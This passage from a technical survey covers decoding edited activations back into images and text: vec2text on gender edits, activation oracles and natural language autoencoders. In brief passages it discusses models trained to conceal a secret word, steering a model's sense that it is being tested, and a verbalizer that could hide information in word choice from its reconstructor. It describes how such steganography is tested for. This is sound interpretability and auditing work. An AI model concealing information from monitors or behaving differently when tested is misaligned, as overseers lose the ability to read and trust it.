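3. For each pair, calculate the difference at every pixel from its red, green and blue values: Δ = √((R − R′)² + (G − G′)² + (B − B′)²).
4. At each pixel, take the median of the five differences.

If a pixel is (100, 150, 200) in the unedited reconstruction and (130, 150, 160) in the edited one, the difference is √(30² + 0² + 40²) = 50. If the five seeds give differences of 50, 47, 52, 49 and 3 at this pixel, the median is 49, so the map shows a strong change. At another pixel the differences are 2, 4, 3, 90 and 5, and the median is 4. The map doesn't show the one large change, which is useful if it was an accident of that seed.

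The original and edited activations must be decoded with the same random seed. Different noise can change many details of the image even when the activation is the same, and these changes would otherwise be mixed up with the effect of the edit.

Their example uses four photographs of indigo buntings, which are small blue birds, and three concepts found in ConvNeXt's activations for that class. Weakening the first concept changed mainly the sky and background, weakening the second changed the bird's head and breast, and weakening the third changed the branches and leaves. The maps of these changes have the full resolution of the decoded picture, whereas the usual method enlarges a coarse grid and shows only a blurry region.

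These maps have drawbacks for finding side effects. Neukirch and colleagues rescale each map before displaying it and mask everything below a third of the scale as unaffected. This makes the concept easier to identify but would also hide a weak change elsewhere in the picture. The median hides any change that occurs with only one or two of the five seeds. A difference of 50 shows where the picture changed but not how. The sky could have become darker, or a cloud could have replaced it. Looking at the unmasked pairs of pictures is better for this purpose.

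The bird example also shrinks a component, which is the easier kind of edit; amplifying concepts worked less well. Most steering adds a vector instead, so the evidence for FeatInv-Viz is weakest for the kind of edit researchers usually make.

Neukirch and colleagues also mixed pairs of photographs by taking weighted averages of their ConvNeXt feature maps, then decoded the averages and re-encoded the resulting pictures. The cosine similarity between the re-encoded and mixed maps was highest when one photograph had all the weight and typically lowest when the weights were equal. Some of the mixed pictures still looked sensible, with the bird from one photograph in the landscape of the other, so a plausible picture can be a poor match for the edited activation. Replacing a region of one map with a region of another was more predictable and mostly changed only the corresponding part of the picture.

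FeatInv, which was trained on ImageNet, reproduced what paintings and other artistic images depicted better than it reproduced their style. If an edit changed a picture's style, the decoded image might therefore not show it.

### Colour edits with a known answer

FeatInv-Viz explores concepts whose meaning is unknown, so there is no correct picture to compare with the result. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) tested edits that do have a correct picture.

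The target models are the image encoders SigLIP and SigLIP2. At the lowest resolution, these turn a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 by 14 patches with 768 numbers each. The total of 150,528 numbers equals the number of colour values in the picture, so the patches have room for a great deal of detail. The decoder, much like Dosovitskiy and Brox's, is a fairly small network trained on 115,000 photographs to minimize squared pixel error. It first rescales the activation of every patch to length 1, so it can't show an edit that changes only the length.

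Images reconstructed from unedited features were more similar to the originals for SigLIP2 than for SigLIP at all four resolutions tested, as measured by CLIP or SigLIP2. The differences were statistically significant. SigLIP and SigLIP2 have the same architecture, but SigLIP learned only to match pictures with text, while SigLIP2 also learned to write captions and predict hidden parts of pictures. This extra training probably helps SigLIP2 keep more visual detail, so decoding can reveal more about an edit in some encoders than in others.

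The main edit swaps red and blue. Allakhverdov and colleagues took 1,024 photographs and made a copy of each with the red and blue channels exchanged. They encoded both versions and looked for a matrix Q that turns the activation f of each patch into the activation f* of the same patch after the swap:

minimize Σ ‖Qf − f*‖², subject to QᵀQ = I

Q must be orthogonal, so it can rotate and reflect activations but not stretch them. Finding Q is then the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. If USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the sum of all products f*fᵀ, then Q = UVᵀ. Q was then adjusted so that applying it twice changes nothing (QQ = I), because swapping red and blue twice restores the original picture.

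In a toy version, an activation has two numbers, one for red and one for blue, and Q swaps them, turning (0.9, 0.2) into (0.2, 0.9). Q leaves the direction (1, 1), the total amount of colour, unchanged and flips the sign of (1, −1), the contrast between red and blue. These are the eigenvectors of Q, with eigenvalues 1 and −1.

The two conditions together force the eigenvalues to be 1 or −1, so those values are not evidence about SigLIP2. But Allakhverdov and colleagues also fitted a matrix by ordinary regression, without either condition, and its eigenvalues still clustered near 1 and −1. This suggests that the encoder represents the swap approximately as a reflection.

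They then tested Q on new photographs by comparing two decodings:

- the decoding of the activations after Q has edited them;
- the decoding of the activations that the encoder produces for a photograph with swapped colours.

The two decoded pictures were nearly identical in the examples. The comparison is well designed because the same decoder produces both pictures, so its blur and biases affect both. Comparing the decoded edit with the swapped photograph itself would mix errors from the edit with errors from the decoder. But the evidence for the edit is still visual, because the statistical tests cover only unedited reconstructions.

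The second edit weakens blue. The matrix is allowed to shrink activations, and Allakhverdov and colleagues fitted it to pairs of photographs in which the blue channel of one was 0.9 times as strong as in the other. Applying the edit twelve times should leave 0.9¹², or about 28%, of the blue. Repeating it endlessly should remove all the blue and leave everything else unchanged, which is only possible if each eigenvalue is either 1 or smaller than 1 in absolute value. The fitted matrix met this condition, and the decoded pictures lost more blue with each round, as predicted.

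The third edit adds colour to greyscale photographs. No fixed rule for pixels can do this, because the right colour depends on what the picture shows. But a linear map fitted to pairs of greyscale and colour photographs gave plausible colours to skin, trees, grass, sky and animals with a uniform colour, though it was less reliable for objects that come in many colours. Plausible colours in a decoded picture can also come from the decoder, as with Dosovitskiy and Brox's green grass. If the unedited reconstruction of the same greyscale photograph is grey, the edit supplied the colour.

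Allakhverdov and colleagues kept the decoder and the edits independent. They trained the decoder only on unedited activations, fitted the edits without using the decoder, and used different training pictures for each. The decoder therefore could not have learned to make these edits look successful.

Allakhverdov and colleagues fitted each of their three colour edits to pairs of real pictures. The edited activations should therefore be close to ones the encoder produces for real pictures, and the decoder is likely to handle them well. An arbitrary steering vector is not fitted to such pairs. The researchers warn that the decoder may return implausible pictures for activations unlike those in its training data, but their colour edits hardly test this. All three edits also change the whole picture. If an edit changed only one small object, the decoder's local distortions could be as large as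 the edit's effect.

When Savietto and colleagues made vision-language models describe a red rose as blue, by contrast, their only evidence was the model's answer about one object. A decoded picture could show whether the leaves and background had changed colour as well. It could also help explain failures. When they took the colour directions from ordinary probes, Qwen and Gemma named the new colour only 3.7% of the time. It's hard to tell from the answers alone whether the activations still encoded the old colour or the models failed to use the new one.

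### Edits to CLIP and to sparse-autoencoder features

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 edit activations along sparse autoencoder directions and show the resulting pictures. In some, the picture is the target model's own output. For example, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) amplifies features in Stable Diffusion's text encoder and finds consistent changes in the generated pictures. This is a behavioural test, like the edits to SDXL, because the text encoder is part of the generator.

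*CASL* (2026) goes further by using the resulting picture to train its edits to a diffusion model's activations. The loss rewards the intended change, such as a smile, and penalizes other differences from the original pixels. This is a reasonable way to make an image editor, but because the edits are trained to produce a good picture, a good picture isn't an independent check on what they did to the activations.

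Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, used a separate decoder, a version of unCLIP based on Stable Diffusion. They set one feature of a sparse autoencoder for CLIP to a high value of 50 and set all the others either to zero or to the values that the encoder produces for a blank white picture. They scored each decoded picture by its average similarity to the 16 pictures that activate the feature most strongly. The average was 0.64 with the other features at zero and 0.65 with the white picture. Their own method, which replaces weak features with supervised concepts, reached 0.66 in both cases.

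Many pictures for the ordinary features were noisy, and Kulkarni and colleagues chose their measure partly because noisy pictures would make a comparison with text unreliable. The noise is an unintended change, but the experiment can't show many others because an empty or white starting point contains no objects, background or style that the edit could damage. To look for side effects, one needs to edit the activation of a real picture with plenty of content.

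Bender and colleagues do this. Their method, DiDAE, edits the activation z that CLIP or another encoder produces for a picture:

z′ = z + (c′ − c)v

Here v is a direction from a sparse autoencoder or labelled examples, and c is its current strength in the picture. The edit changes c to c′, the highest or lowest strength found in a set of validation pictures. This keeps the edited component within its natural range, though the activation as a whole may still be unnatural.

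A single CLIP activation leaves much of a picture undetermined, so Bender and colleagues also compute the noise from which the diffusion decoder would generate the original photograph. They decode the edited activation with this noise, which preserves details such as pose and layout. With their standard method, decoding the unedited activation returns the original photograph almost exactly.

Such a perfect baseline can be misleading, because the stored noise may contain nearly the whole picture. Bender and colleagues note that at full strength, the decoder for natural photographs responds little to an edit to the activation. They compensate by setting a parameter called guidance to 2 for these photographs, which doubles the activation's influence at each decoding step, compared with decoding without an activation. The size of a decoded difference therefore depends on the decoder's settings,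 so a small difference doesn't prove that the edit was small.

Their experiments with photographs of faces show how much the strength of the edit matters. They varied a factor l in

c′ = (1 − l)c

where l = 1 removes the component completely and l = 2 reverses it. Up to l = 1, the decoded faces barely changed, and from l = 5 they no longer looked natural. The bird example used the equivalent of l = 0.75 and produced clear differences, but there the edit applied to a whole subspace at every position, and no stored noise held the original in place. Bender and colleagues also believe that such encoders spread a concept over several redundant directions, in which case removing one would leave most of the concept intact.

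The face images also show how an edit can change a correlated attribute. In the training data for a hair-colour classifier, blond hair went together with being female. An older method, which moves the activation straight towards the classifier's other answer, changed gender and makeup along with hair colour. DiDAE has separate directions for hair colour and gender, and its edits mostly changed one or the other. On a score for how far an edit is confined to one attribute, DiDAE reached 61% and the older method 21%. The comparison somewhat favours DiDAE because the model that calculates the score learned from the same labels as DiDAE's directions. But Bender and colleagues also show randomly chosen examples, and in these too DiDAE's edits are better confined to one attribute.

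The results for natural photographs are less clear-cut. Bender and colleagues studied a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars, using a public sparse autoencoder with 6,144 features. One feature was automatically labeled "tracks". In the decoded pictures, strengthening it often turned the whole scene into a view straight down a railway line, sometimes with no car left, so the feature doesn't simply stand for rails. The classifier classified the empty track as a freight car. Another feature was labeled "bin" but changed the body of the car. The labels and the classifier's decision would not have revealed these effects.

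Bender and colleagues suspect that the "tracks" edits change the picture so much because photographs of trains fall into separate groups with few intermediate cases. The decoder would then have to jump from one group to another. They haven't tested this explanation, and it leaves open how much of the new scene is in the edited activation and how much the decoder added.

Each decoded picture is checked by re-encoding it. An edit counts as verified if the real classifier changes its decision on the decoded picture and the intended component has moved in the right direction. Many edits that appear successful fail this check. In a task with fireboats and lifeboats, a calculation on the activations alone predicted that editing a feature labelled "hertfordshire" would change the decision for 309 pictures, but only 4 passed. For a feature that represents jets of water, 92 of 444 passed. A failure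 can mean that the edit has little effect on the classifier or that the decoder did not render it.

However, the check does not detect side effects. It tests only which way one component moved and ignores the other 6,143, so 40 of the "tracks" edits passed. Bender and colleagues applied a stricter rule to artificial pictures that each contain a few three-digit numbers. They switched off the feature for one number, decoded the result, and kept the before-and-after pair only if re-encoding showed that this feature alone had disappeared. In the pairs they show, one number disappears and its neighbours stay the same. Because the pairs were selected this way, they do not show how often an edit removes only the intended feature.

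## Turning edited text embeddings back into sentences

A text encoder turns a whole passage into a single activation, usually called an embedding. Search engines compare embeddings to find texts with similar meanings, and researchers edit them to remove or change information such as the gender of the person a text describes. When an activation is ambiguous, an image decoder can return a blur or a blend, but a text decoder still has to output particular words, such as "he" or "she".

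### Guessing, re-encoding and correcting

Most work on edited embeddings uses a decoder called vec2text. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, developed it to show that companies which store embeddings instead of documents are not protecting anyone's privacy. It looks for the text whose embedding is most similar to a given embedding e:

x̂ = argmax_x cos(φ(x), e)

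Here φ is the encoder. Trying every possible text is out of the question, so vec2text learns how to search:

1. A language model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings writes a first guess from e alone.
2. The encoder turns the guess into its own embedding, ê.
3. A second model, the corrector, receives e, ê, the remaining difference e − ê and the words of the guess, and writes a new version.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, often 20 or 50 times.

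One test sentence describes Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name but the wrong birthday and town, and called him only an artist. Its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the target. The second guess had the right year and profession, and its similarity was already 0.99, although the day and town were still wrong. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact. Details like these barely change an embedding, so a decoded text can contain factual errors even when its embedding almost matches the target.

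Vec2text's first guess was never exactly right on 32-token Wikipedia passages encoded with GTR-base, but fifty rounds of correction recovered 41% of them word for word. The rate rose to 92% when vec2text kept several candidates in each round and continued with those whose embeddings were closest to the target. Re-encoding each guess is essential. In a separate comparison, a corrector that saw ê, the embedding of the current guess, recovered 52% of the passages, while one that didn't recovered 4%. The first guess matters much less, since starting from random tokens gave 50% exact matches after 20 rounds, compared with 52% from the usual guess. The final text therefore depends mainly on the embedding.

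Longer texts are much harder to recover. With an OpenAI encoder, the exact-match rate was 61% for 32-token passages but 8% for passages averaging 81 tokens. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reproduced the main results and found the same sensitivity to length. They also recovered some passwords, which suggests that vec2text can recover text from an embedding even when plausible wording is no help. Less searching also lowers accuracy. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, allowed at most five rounds with one candidate each, and recovered 11% of short general instructions from GTR-base embeddings and 24.5% from those of a newer OpenAI model.

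These figures are for embeddings of real texts. When Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every number in GTR-base embeddings, the BLEU score, which measures shared word sequences, fell to 13% of its previous value. An edit changes an embedding more systematically than noise does, but a decoder that works well before the edit may still work badly after it.

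### A biography before and after a gender edit

Avitan and colleagues used vec2text to decode gender edits. Their texts come from BiasBios, a collection of short online biographies labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. GTR-base averages its last-layer activations over tokens to produce one embedding per biography. The decoder handles up to 64 tokens, slightly fewer than the median biography contains. Its first-guess model was trained on Wikipedia passages and then on the biographies.

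They compared three edits: LEACE, which erases the linear information about gender; MiMiC, which matches the mean and covariance of the other gender; and MiMiC+, which pushes further in the same direction:

h' = MiMiC(h) + 2(μ₁ − μ₀)

As before, μ₀ is the mean of the old class and μ₁ is the mean of the new class. The paper's formula swaps the two means, which would push the embedding towards the old gender, but the decoded texts show that the edit moved it towards the new one.

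One of the biographies describes a children's doctor called Ahn. The encoder computes the embedding, MiMiC moves it from male to female, and vec2text decodes it both with and without the edit:

| | Unedited reconstruction | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Dr. Ahn | Dr. Ahn |
| Pronouns | he | she, her |
| Medical school | Northwestern University | Northwestern University |
| Residency | Children's Memorial Hospital | Children's Hospital, in pediatrics |
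| Certified by | American Board of Pediatrics | American Academy of Nurse Practitioners |

The pronouns changed as intended. The shortened hospital name is a small variation of the kind vec2text often introduces by itself. The change to the certificate is more interesting, because the edited text describes someone who went to medical school and then qualified as a nurse. The toy steering vector at the start also moved a man's profession towards nursing.

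Some differences come from mistakes in the unedited reconstruction. In another biography, that reconstruction calls Penn State's business school "Smeath", and the edited version has the correct name, Smeal. The decoder happened to get the name wrong the first time, and the edit didn't teach it to the encoder.

Five native English speakers judged whether the texts described a man or a woman, with 100 judgements for each row and version:

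| Edit | Texts about | Read as male | Read as female |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMiC to male | women | 3% → 82% | 97% → 17% |
| MiMiC to female | men | 90% → 9% | 10% → 86% |
| MiMiC+ to male | women | 12% → 84% | 87% → 16% |
| MiMiC+ to female | men | 91% → 9% | 9% → 88% |
| LEACE | women | 11% → 66% | 85% → 26% |
| LEACE | men | 92% → 64% | 5% → 32% |

The first number in each pair is for the original biographies and the second is for the decoded edits. MiMiC usually worked, but a nurse called Naomi was still "she" after the edit to male. The extra push in MiMiC+ achieved little more and made the texts more stereotyped. For example, plain MiMiC gave the Florida lawyer Barry Wax a practice that included family law, and MiMiC+ added child custody and "spousal care".

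After the MiMiC edit to male, the raters also found the original text more readable in 71 of 100 pairs and the edited text more readable in 21. For grammar, they preferred the original in 37 pairs and the edited text in 6, and saw no difference in 57. The 37 to 6 split is strong evidence that the grammar suffered some damage. Avitan and colleagues conclude that it didn't, because the original won fewer than half of the comparisons, but their test counts every tie against the original. The decoder may have caused part of the damage, since the raters compared the edited texts with the originals and not with unedited reconstructions.

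Perplexity, an automatic measure of fluency, showed no such damage. It is lower for text that a language model can predict more easily, and it averaged 22.6 for the originals, 18.2 for unedited reconstructions and 18.3 for reconstructions after MiMiC edits. The decoder writes predictable prose whether or not the embedding has been edited, so fluent output is poor evidence that an edit did no harm.

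Decoding also loses information about professions. A classifier trained on original biographies identified the profession 86.4% of the time, while one trained on unedited reconstructions did so only 81.5% of the time. The true loss may be smaller because, judging by the numbers of texts in the paper, the 14,560 training biographies seem to be part of the 39,369 used for evaluation. The first classifier would then have been trained on the exact wording of more than a third of the test texts. Either way, some changes of profession would appear in the decoded texts even if the edits changed only gender.

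The decoded texts still preserve enough information to be useful as training data. Training the classifier on both the original and MiMiC+ texts reduced the gender gap in how often it recognised a profession from 14.3 to 10.6 points, while accuracy fell only to 85.8%. Deleting explicit gender words instead reduced the gap to 11.2 points.

### Which words the edit changed

To find changes across thousands of biographies, Avitan and colleagues counted words, with the unedited reconstructions as the baseline. Let p_orig, p_rec and p_edit be a word's share of all the words in the originals, the unedited reconstructions and the decoded edits. The total change on a log scale then splits into two parts:

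log(p_edit / p_orig) = log(p_rec / p_orig) + log(p_edit / p_rec)

The first part on the right is the change caused by inversion alone. Subtracting it leaves the measure they use, which they call a log-odds ratio:

log(p_edit / p_rec)

They derive it from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a condition c occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

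PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))]

The two conditions are "edited" and "unedited", each with probability ½. Subtracting one PMI from the other cancels p(w) and the ½, leaving the same ratio.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "developer" occurs 40 times per 100,000 words in women's biographies, 30 times in their unedited reconstructions and 60 times in reconstructions after an edit to male. The word is 1.5 times as common after the edit as in the originals, a log change of 0.405. But inversion alone made it rarer, with a log change of −0.288. Subtracting this from the total change gives the effect of the edit, 0.405 + 0.288 = 0.693, or log 2, so the edit doubled the word's frequency relative to the unedited reconstructions.

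When MiMiC changed women's biographies to male, "developer" was among the words that rose most in frequency, along with "mr", "him" and "managers", while "caring", "classrooms" and "lingerie" fell. When it changed men's biographies to female, "ms", "maternal", "newborn" and "colleagues" rose, while "enterprise", "hardware" and "prof" fell. In the decoded biographies of male doctors, "Ms" often replaced "Dr."

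The full lists are less tidy than this selection suggests. The 30 words that fell most after the edit to female include "0560" and "kau" but not "he" or "his". Ranking by ratio favours rare words, so a word that drops from five occurrences to none can rank above a pronoun that drops from thousands of occurrences to hundreds. Grouping the words into themes also takes some interpretation. Avitan and colleagues count "esl", presumably English as a second language, among the professional and technical terms that rose in texts changed to male, although they otherwise associate teaching with women. The changes in titles and medical jobs are easier to trust because they also appear in the sample texts.

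### Side effects or part of the concept?

Anyone who wants to change a doctor's gender and gets a nurse will call this a side effect. But MiMiC did what its formula requires. It makes men's embeddings resemble women's embeddings in BiasBios, where women are more often nurses. Avitan and colleagues take the new vocabulary as evidence that language models encode subtle cues that correlate with gender. Three different causes could produce it:

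- The encoder may represent gender and profession together, so that no edit could change one without the other.
- The encoder may keep them apart, but the edit changes both because they are correlated in the data.
- The decoder may add the stereotype. It is a language model trained on the same biographies, and once it has written "she", it may find "nurse" more likely.

The log-odds measure doesn't rule out the last of these. It removes errors that the decoder makes both with and without the edit. But the unedited reconstruction of a man's biography contains "he", so a decoder tendency triggered by "she" appears only after the edit.

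Later work on the same kind of data helps to separate these causes. Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, took 628 biographies of up to 32 tokens and swapped the gender words by rule, so that "he" became "she" and nothing else changed. He encoded the swapped texts and decoded them with vec2text. He also edited the embeddings of the original texts with several methods and decoded those. The table gives the share of gender words in the output that match the new gender, and the BLEU overlap with the swapped text:

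| Source of the decoded embedding | Correct gender words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding the swapped text | 98% | 78.7 |
| Adding the difference of means | 46% | 61.0 |
| Linear optimal transport (as in MiMiC) | 65% | 60.5 |
| MUtE | 85% | 32.9 |

The first row matters most because it shows that the encoder has an embedding for nearly the same biography with the other gender, and that the decoder can turn it back into text without rewriting the career. So neither the encoder nor the decoder requires a doctor to become a nurse when the gender changes. The edits don't reach that embedding, most likely because the groups used to fit them differ in more than gender. This evidence comes from shorter texts and a separately trained vec2text model, so Avitan and colleagues' decoder could still have added some stereotypes.

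The two linear edits often changed only some of the pronouns, with results such as "He received her BA". Avitan and colleagues' higher success rates with MiMiC may be partly due to their decoder, which was trained on biographies and could have learned from them to make pronouns agree. Such a decoder would hide an incomplete edit by correcting mismatched pronouns.

MUtE, Saillenfest's own method, maps the embeddings of both genders to a common distribution and then runs the other gender's map backwards. He attributes its low overlap to a more thorough edit and argues that the linear methods score well because they leave so much of the text alone. That is partly right, but the swapped texts have 98% correct gender words and the highest overlap, so a thorough change of gender doesn't require much rewriting. In one of his examples, MUtE changed "he" to "she" but also moved a college from Pennsylvania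 to South Carolina, which is clearly a side effect.

One objection to using swapped texts as the standard is that swapping the gender words leaves everything else that correlates with gender unchanged. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) call these texts flawed counterfactuals for this reason in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*. A woman with the same career might have written a biography with other interests or another tone. If the edit is supposed to produce that biography, it should change some other words too, but it still shouldn't invent a nursing certificate for someone who trained as a doctor. Researchers need to decide before decoding whether the edit should change only the gender words or also what correlates with gender. Otherwise, they can explain away any unexpected word as part of the concept.

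*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that strong edits to single features in text embeddings often activated related features and changed the meaning in unintended ways.

### Why erased texts come out male

LEACE is meant to remove gender rather than change it, but after the edit raters read 66% of the women's biographies as male, up from 11%, and found only 8% unclear. The edit may have moved the embeddings towards male. It's also possible that the embeddings no longer specified a gender, and the decoder, which had to write some pronoun, usually wrote "he".

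The results for women's biographies fit both explanations, but those for men's biographies count against a push towards male. Such a push should have left men's texts at least as male as before. Instead, the share read as male fell from 92% to 64%, and the share read as female rose from 5% to 32%. If gender is gone and the decoder is guessing, both groups should be read as male at the same rate, and the rates are close, at 64% for men's biographies and 66% for women's. With 100 judgements per group, the uncertainty in this difference is about 13 percentage points either way. Some information about gender may therefore remain, but most of the original 81-point difference has disappeared.

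The edit moved women's embeddings towards male, but it also moved men's towards female, because LEACE replaces the gender component of every embedding with the overall average. The biographies that Avitan and colleagues decoded describe 7,578 men and 6,982 women. If the data used to fit LEACE had a similar balance, the overall average is 52% of the way from the women's average to the men's, close to the midpoint.

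A small preference in the decoder can turn this near balance into a clear majority. Suppose it gives "he" probabilities of 45%, 55% and 60% for three erased biographies. These probabilities average only 53%, but a decoder that always picks the more likely word writes "he" in two of the three. The preference could come from the Wikipedia passages in its training, since most Wikipedia biographies are about men. The decoder's boundary between "he" and "she" may also not be halfway between the two averages. These possibilities are all properties of the decoder, and nobody has tested them.

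Some of the decoded texts are inconsistent about gender, as if the decoder were guessing. One begins with "She" and later calls the same person "Mr. Robinson". Another uses "He" for someone called Diana. The names also show that clues to gender survived the edit, as expected, since LEACE blocks only linear predictors. The ratings suggest that the decoder made little use of those clues.

Guessing could also explain part of the change in vocabulary. After LEACE, women's biographies contained "babies" and "compassion" less often and "authority" more often, while men's gained "colleagues" and "teach". A decoder that has guessed "he" may continue with words it learned from men's biographies.

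A more direct test would be to encode two versions of each decoded text, one with "he" and one with "she". If the edit has erased gender, the two versions should be about equally close to the erased embedding. If the "he" version were consistently closer, that would suggest the edit itself favours male. Even without this test, the men's biographies make the decoder's guess the better explanation, though someone who had decoded only the women's biographies would probably have blamed LEACE.

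### Models that write their own text

GTR-base produces only embeddings, so it needs a decoder to turn them into text. A language model can generate text itself, but it samples words partly at random, so two runs would differ even if an edit did nothing. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) solve this in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* by keeping the randomness fixed, much as FeatInv-Viz uses the same seed for both pictures.

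In their method, the model chooses each word by scoring every candidate, adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score, and picking the highest total. Given an existing sentence, the method works out noise that would have produced it, then runs the edited model with the same noise. Suppose "he" scores 2.0 and "she" 1.5, with noise of 0.1 and 0.4. The totals are 2.1 and 1.9, so the model writes "he". If an edit lowers the score of "he" to 1.7, the totals are 1.8 and 1.9, and the model writes "she". A word stays the same if the edit changes neither the scores nor the preceding text.

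Ravfogel and colleagues tested several edits, including MiMiC for gender, on continuations of 500 Wikipedia openings that were mostly unrelated to the purpose of the edit. The unrelated text changed considerably. Each altered word affects the words after it, so a small change early in a sentence can lead to quite different content. Testing edits on continuations avoids the decoder's errors, but it tests the model's behaviour and can't show information that is in the activation but doesn't affect the text.

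Vec2text doesn't transfer easily to the activations inside a language model. *Rep2Text* (2025) retrained it to recover a text from the activation at the last token, and some of the results were repetitive or unrelated to the original. One suggested reason is that these activations give the corrector less useful feedback than sentence embeddings do.

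## Having a language model describe edited activations

The exact prompt is usually the wrong thing to recover from an activation inside a chat model, although the original passage is the natural thing to recover from a text embedding. The prompt can be thousands of tokens long, and the activation at one position doesn't need to preserve all of them, because attention lets later positions look up earlier ones. Researchers also already have the prompt. They want to know what the model has computed from it, such as which rhyme it is about to write or whether it represents a request as a test.

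Editing an activation makes the prompt an even poorer target for a decoder. Suppose someone adds a steering vector for "this is a test" while the model is fixing a bug. The edited activation should encode both the bug and the test, but there may be no prompt that produces this mixture. A decoder that returns prompts still has to return one, whereas a description can mention both the bug and the test.

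A lens, a readout that takes less compute, turns an activation into a ranked list of single tokens. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, show its limits with a sentence about an object whose gravity traps light. Llama-3.1-8B should get to "black hole" before it answers "event horizon", but the lens returns only "black", ranked eighth, which would fit "black coffee" just as well. Descriptions in whole phrases avoid this problem. But Gong and colleagues cite evidence that when a model without special training describes an activation, familiar word associations can override the information in it, so researchers train models to describe activations.

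### Activation oracles

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on more varied tasks and called them activation oracles. An oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Its input is a line of text containing the layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question. For three activations from a film review, the question might be whether the review is positive.

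After its second layer, the oracle adds each activation v to its own activation h at the matching placeholder:

h' = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the length of h. If h has length 10, the formula adds (6, 0, 8) whether v is (3, 0, 4) or (6, 0, 8). The oracle therefore receives an activation's direction but not its length, so it cannot detect an edit that only makes the activation longer.

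Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on three kinds of task:

- *Questions about a system prompt.* The target model has instructions to behave in some way, for example to talk like a pirate. The oracle receives activations from the conversation and answers questions about the assistant's tone or constraints.
- *Yes-or-no classification.* Questions from seven existing datasets ask, for example, whether a statement is true.
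- *Context prediction.* The oracle receives activations from 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. This needs no labels, so any text will do.

Training used about a million examples and took only 10 GPU hours for an 8-billion-parameter model. All the training activations came from the original models, without edits or further fine-tuning, so training did not guarantee that an oracle could read altered ones.

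Some evidence suggests that oracles can read some information that isn't in the prompt, though they miss most of it. Karvonen and colleagues applied oracles to models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word didn't appear in the prompt, but an oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. To address the worry that oracles merely reconstruct the input text and then reason about it, they also fine-tuned models on facts about fictional people, then gave the models only a person's name. For the open models, oracles correctly answered about 14% of questions about that person, compared with about 5% without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the figure was 35%.

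An oracle can also describe the difference between two activations. Karvonen and colleagues ran the same prompt through a model before and after fine-tuning, subtracted the earlier activations from the later ones, and asked the oracle to describe what was happening in the text. An auditing agent could use the answers to identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, about as well as it could with a method that needed around 100 trial runs for tuning.

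The main advantage of an oracle for checking an edit is that a researcher can ask it a specific question, such as whether a steering vector has changed someone's profession. The main weakness is that the researcher has to think of the question, as with a probe, and the wording can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10% either way. Karvonen and colleagues add that oracles, which aren't trained to express uncertainty, often answer even when they have little information. An open request for a description gives the model fewer hints and can bring up changes the researcher didn't ask about.

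### How a natural language autoencoder learns

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations without being given a question about them. Its two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, start as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. The verbalizer's fixed prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation, scaled to a set length, replaces one token in that prompt. The reconstructor reads the description and predicts the original activation from its own activation at the last token.

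If h is the original activation and z the description, training minimizes the average squared error

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖², with z sampled from AV(h)

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. There are two stages.

In the first stage, Claude Opus 4.5 reads pieces of text and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the lists. This stage is necessary because an untrained verbalizer produces nonsense, but it also shapes much of the style of the later descriptions.

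In the second stage, both parts train together without any example descriptions. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since the correct activation is known. The verbalizer is harder to train because it samples whole words, and a small adjustment to its weights doesn't change a word by a small amount. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, with the reward

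r = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation. If three of them lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely. A penalty also limits how far the verbalizer drifts from readable text.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. The FVE is 0 for a reconstructor that always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect one. The first stage reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

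Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale all activations to length 1, so if the reconstruction ĥ also has length 1, its squared error is 2 − 2cos(h, ĥ). Suppose the activations' average squared distance from h̄ is 0.5 and the average reconstruction error is 0.15. The FVE is then 0.7, and a typical reconstruction has a cosine similarity of about 0.925 to the original. The steered activation in the toy example at the beginning had a similarity of 0.93, so even a good NLA's reconstruction can differ from the original activation as much as an edited activation does.

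The loss rewards descriptions that are useful to the reconstructor, whether or not they are true, and the descriptions contain some false claims. The verbalizer could in principle also encode information in the choice or order of words rather than their meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor must rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

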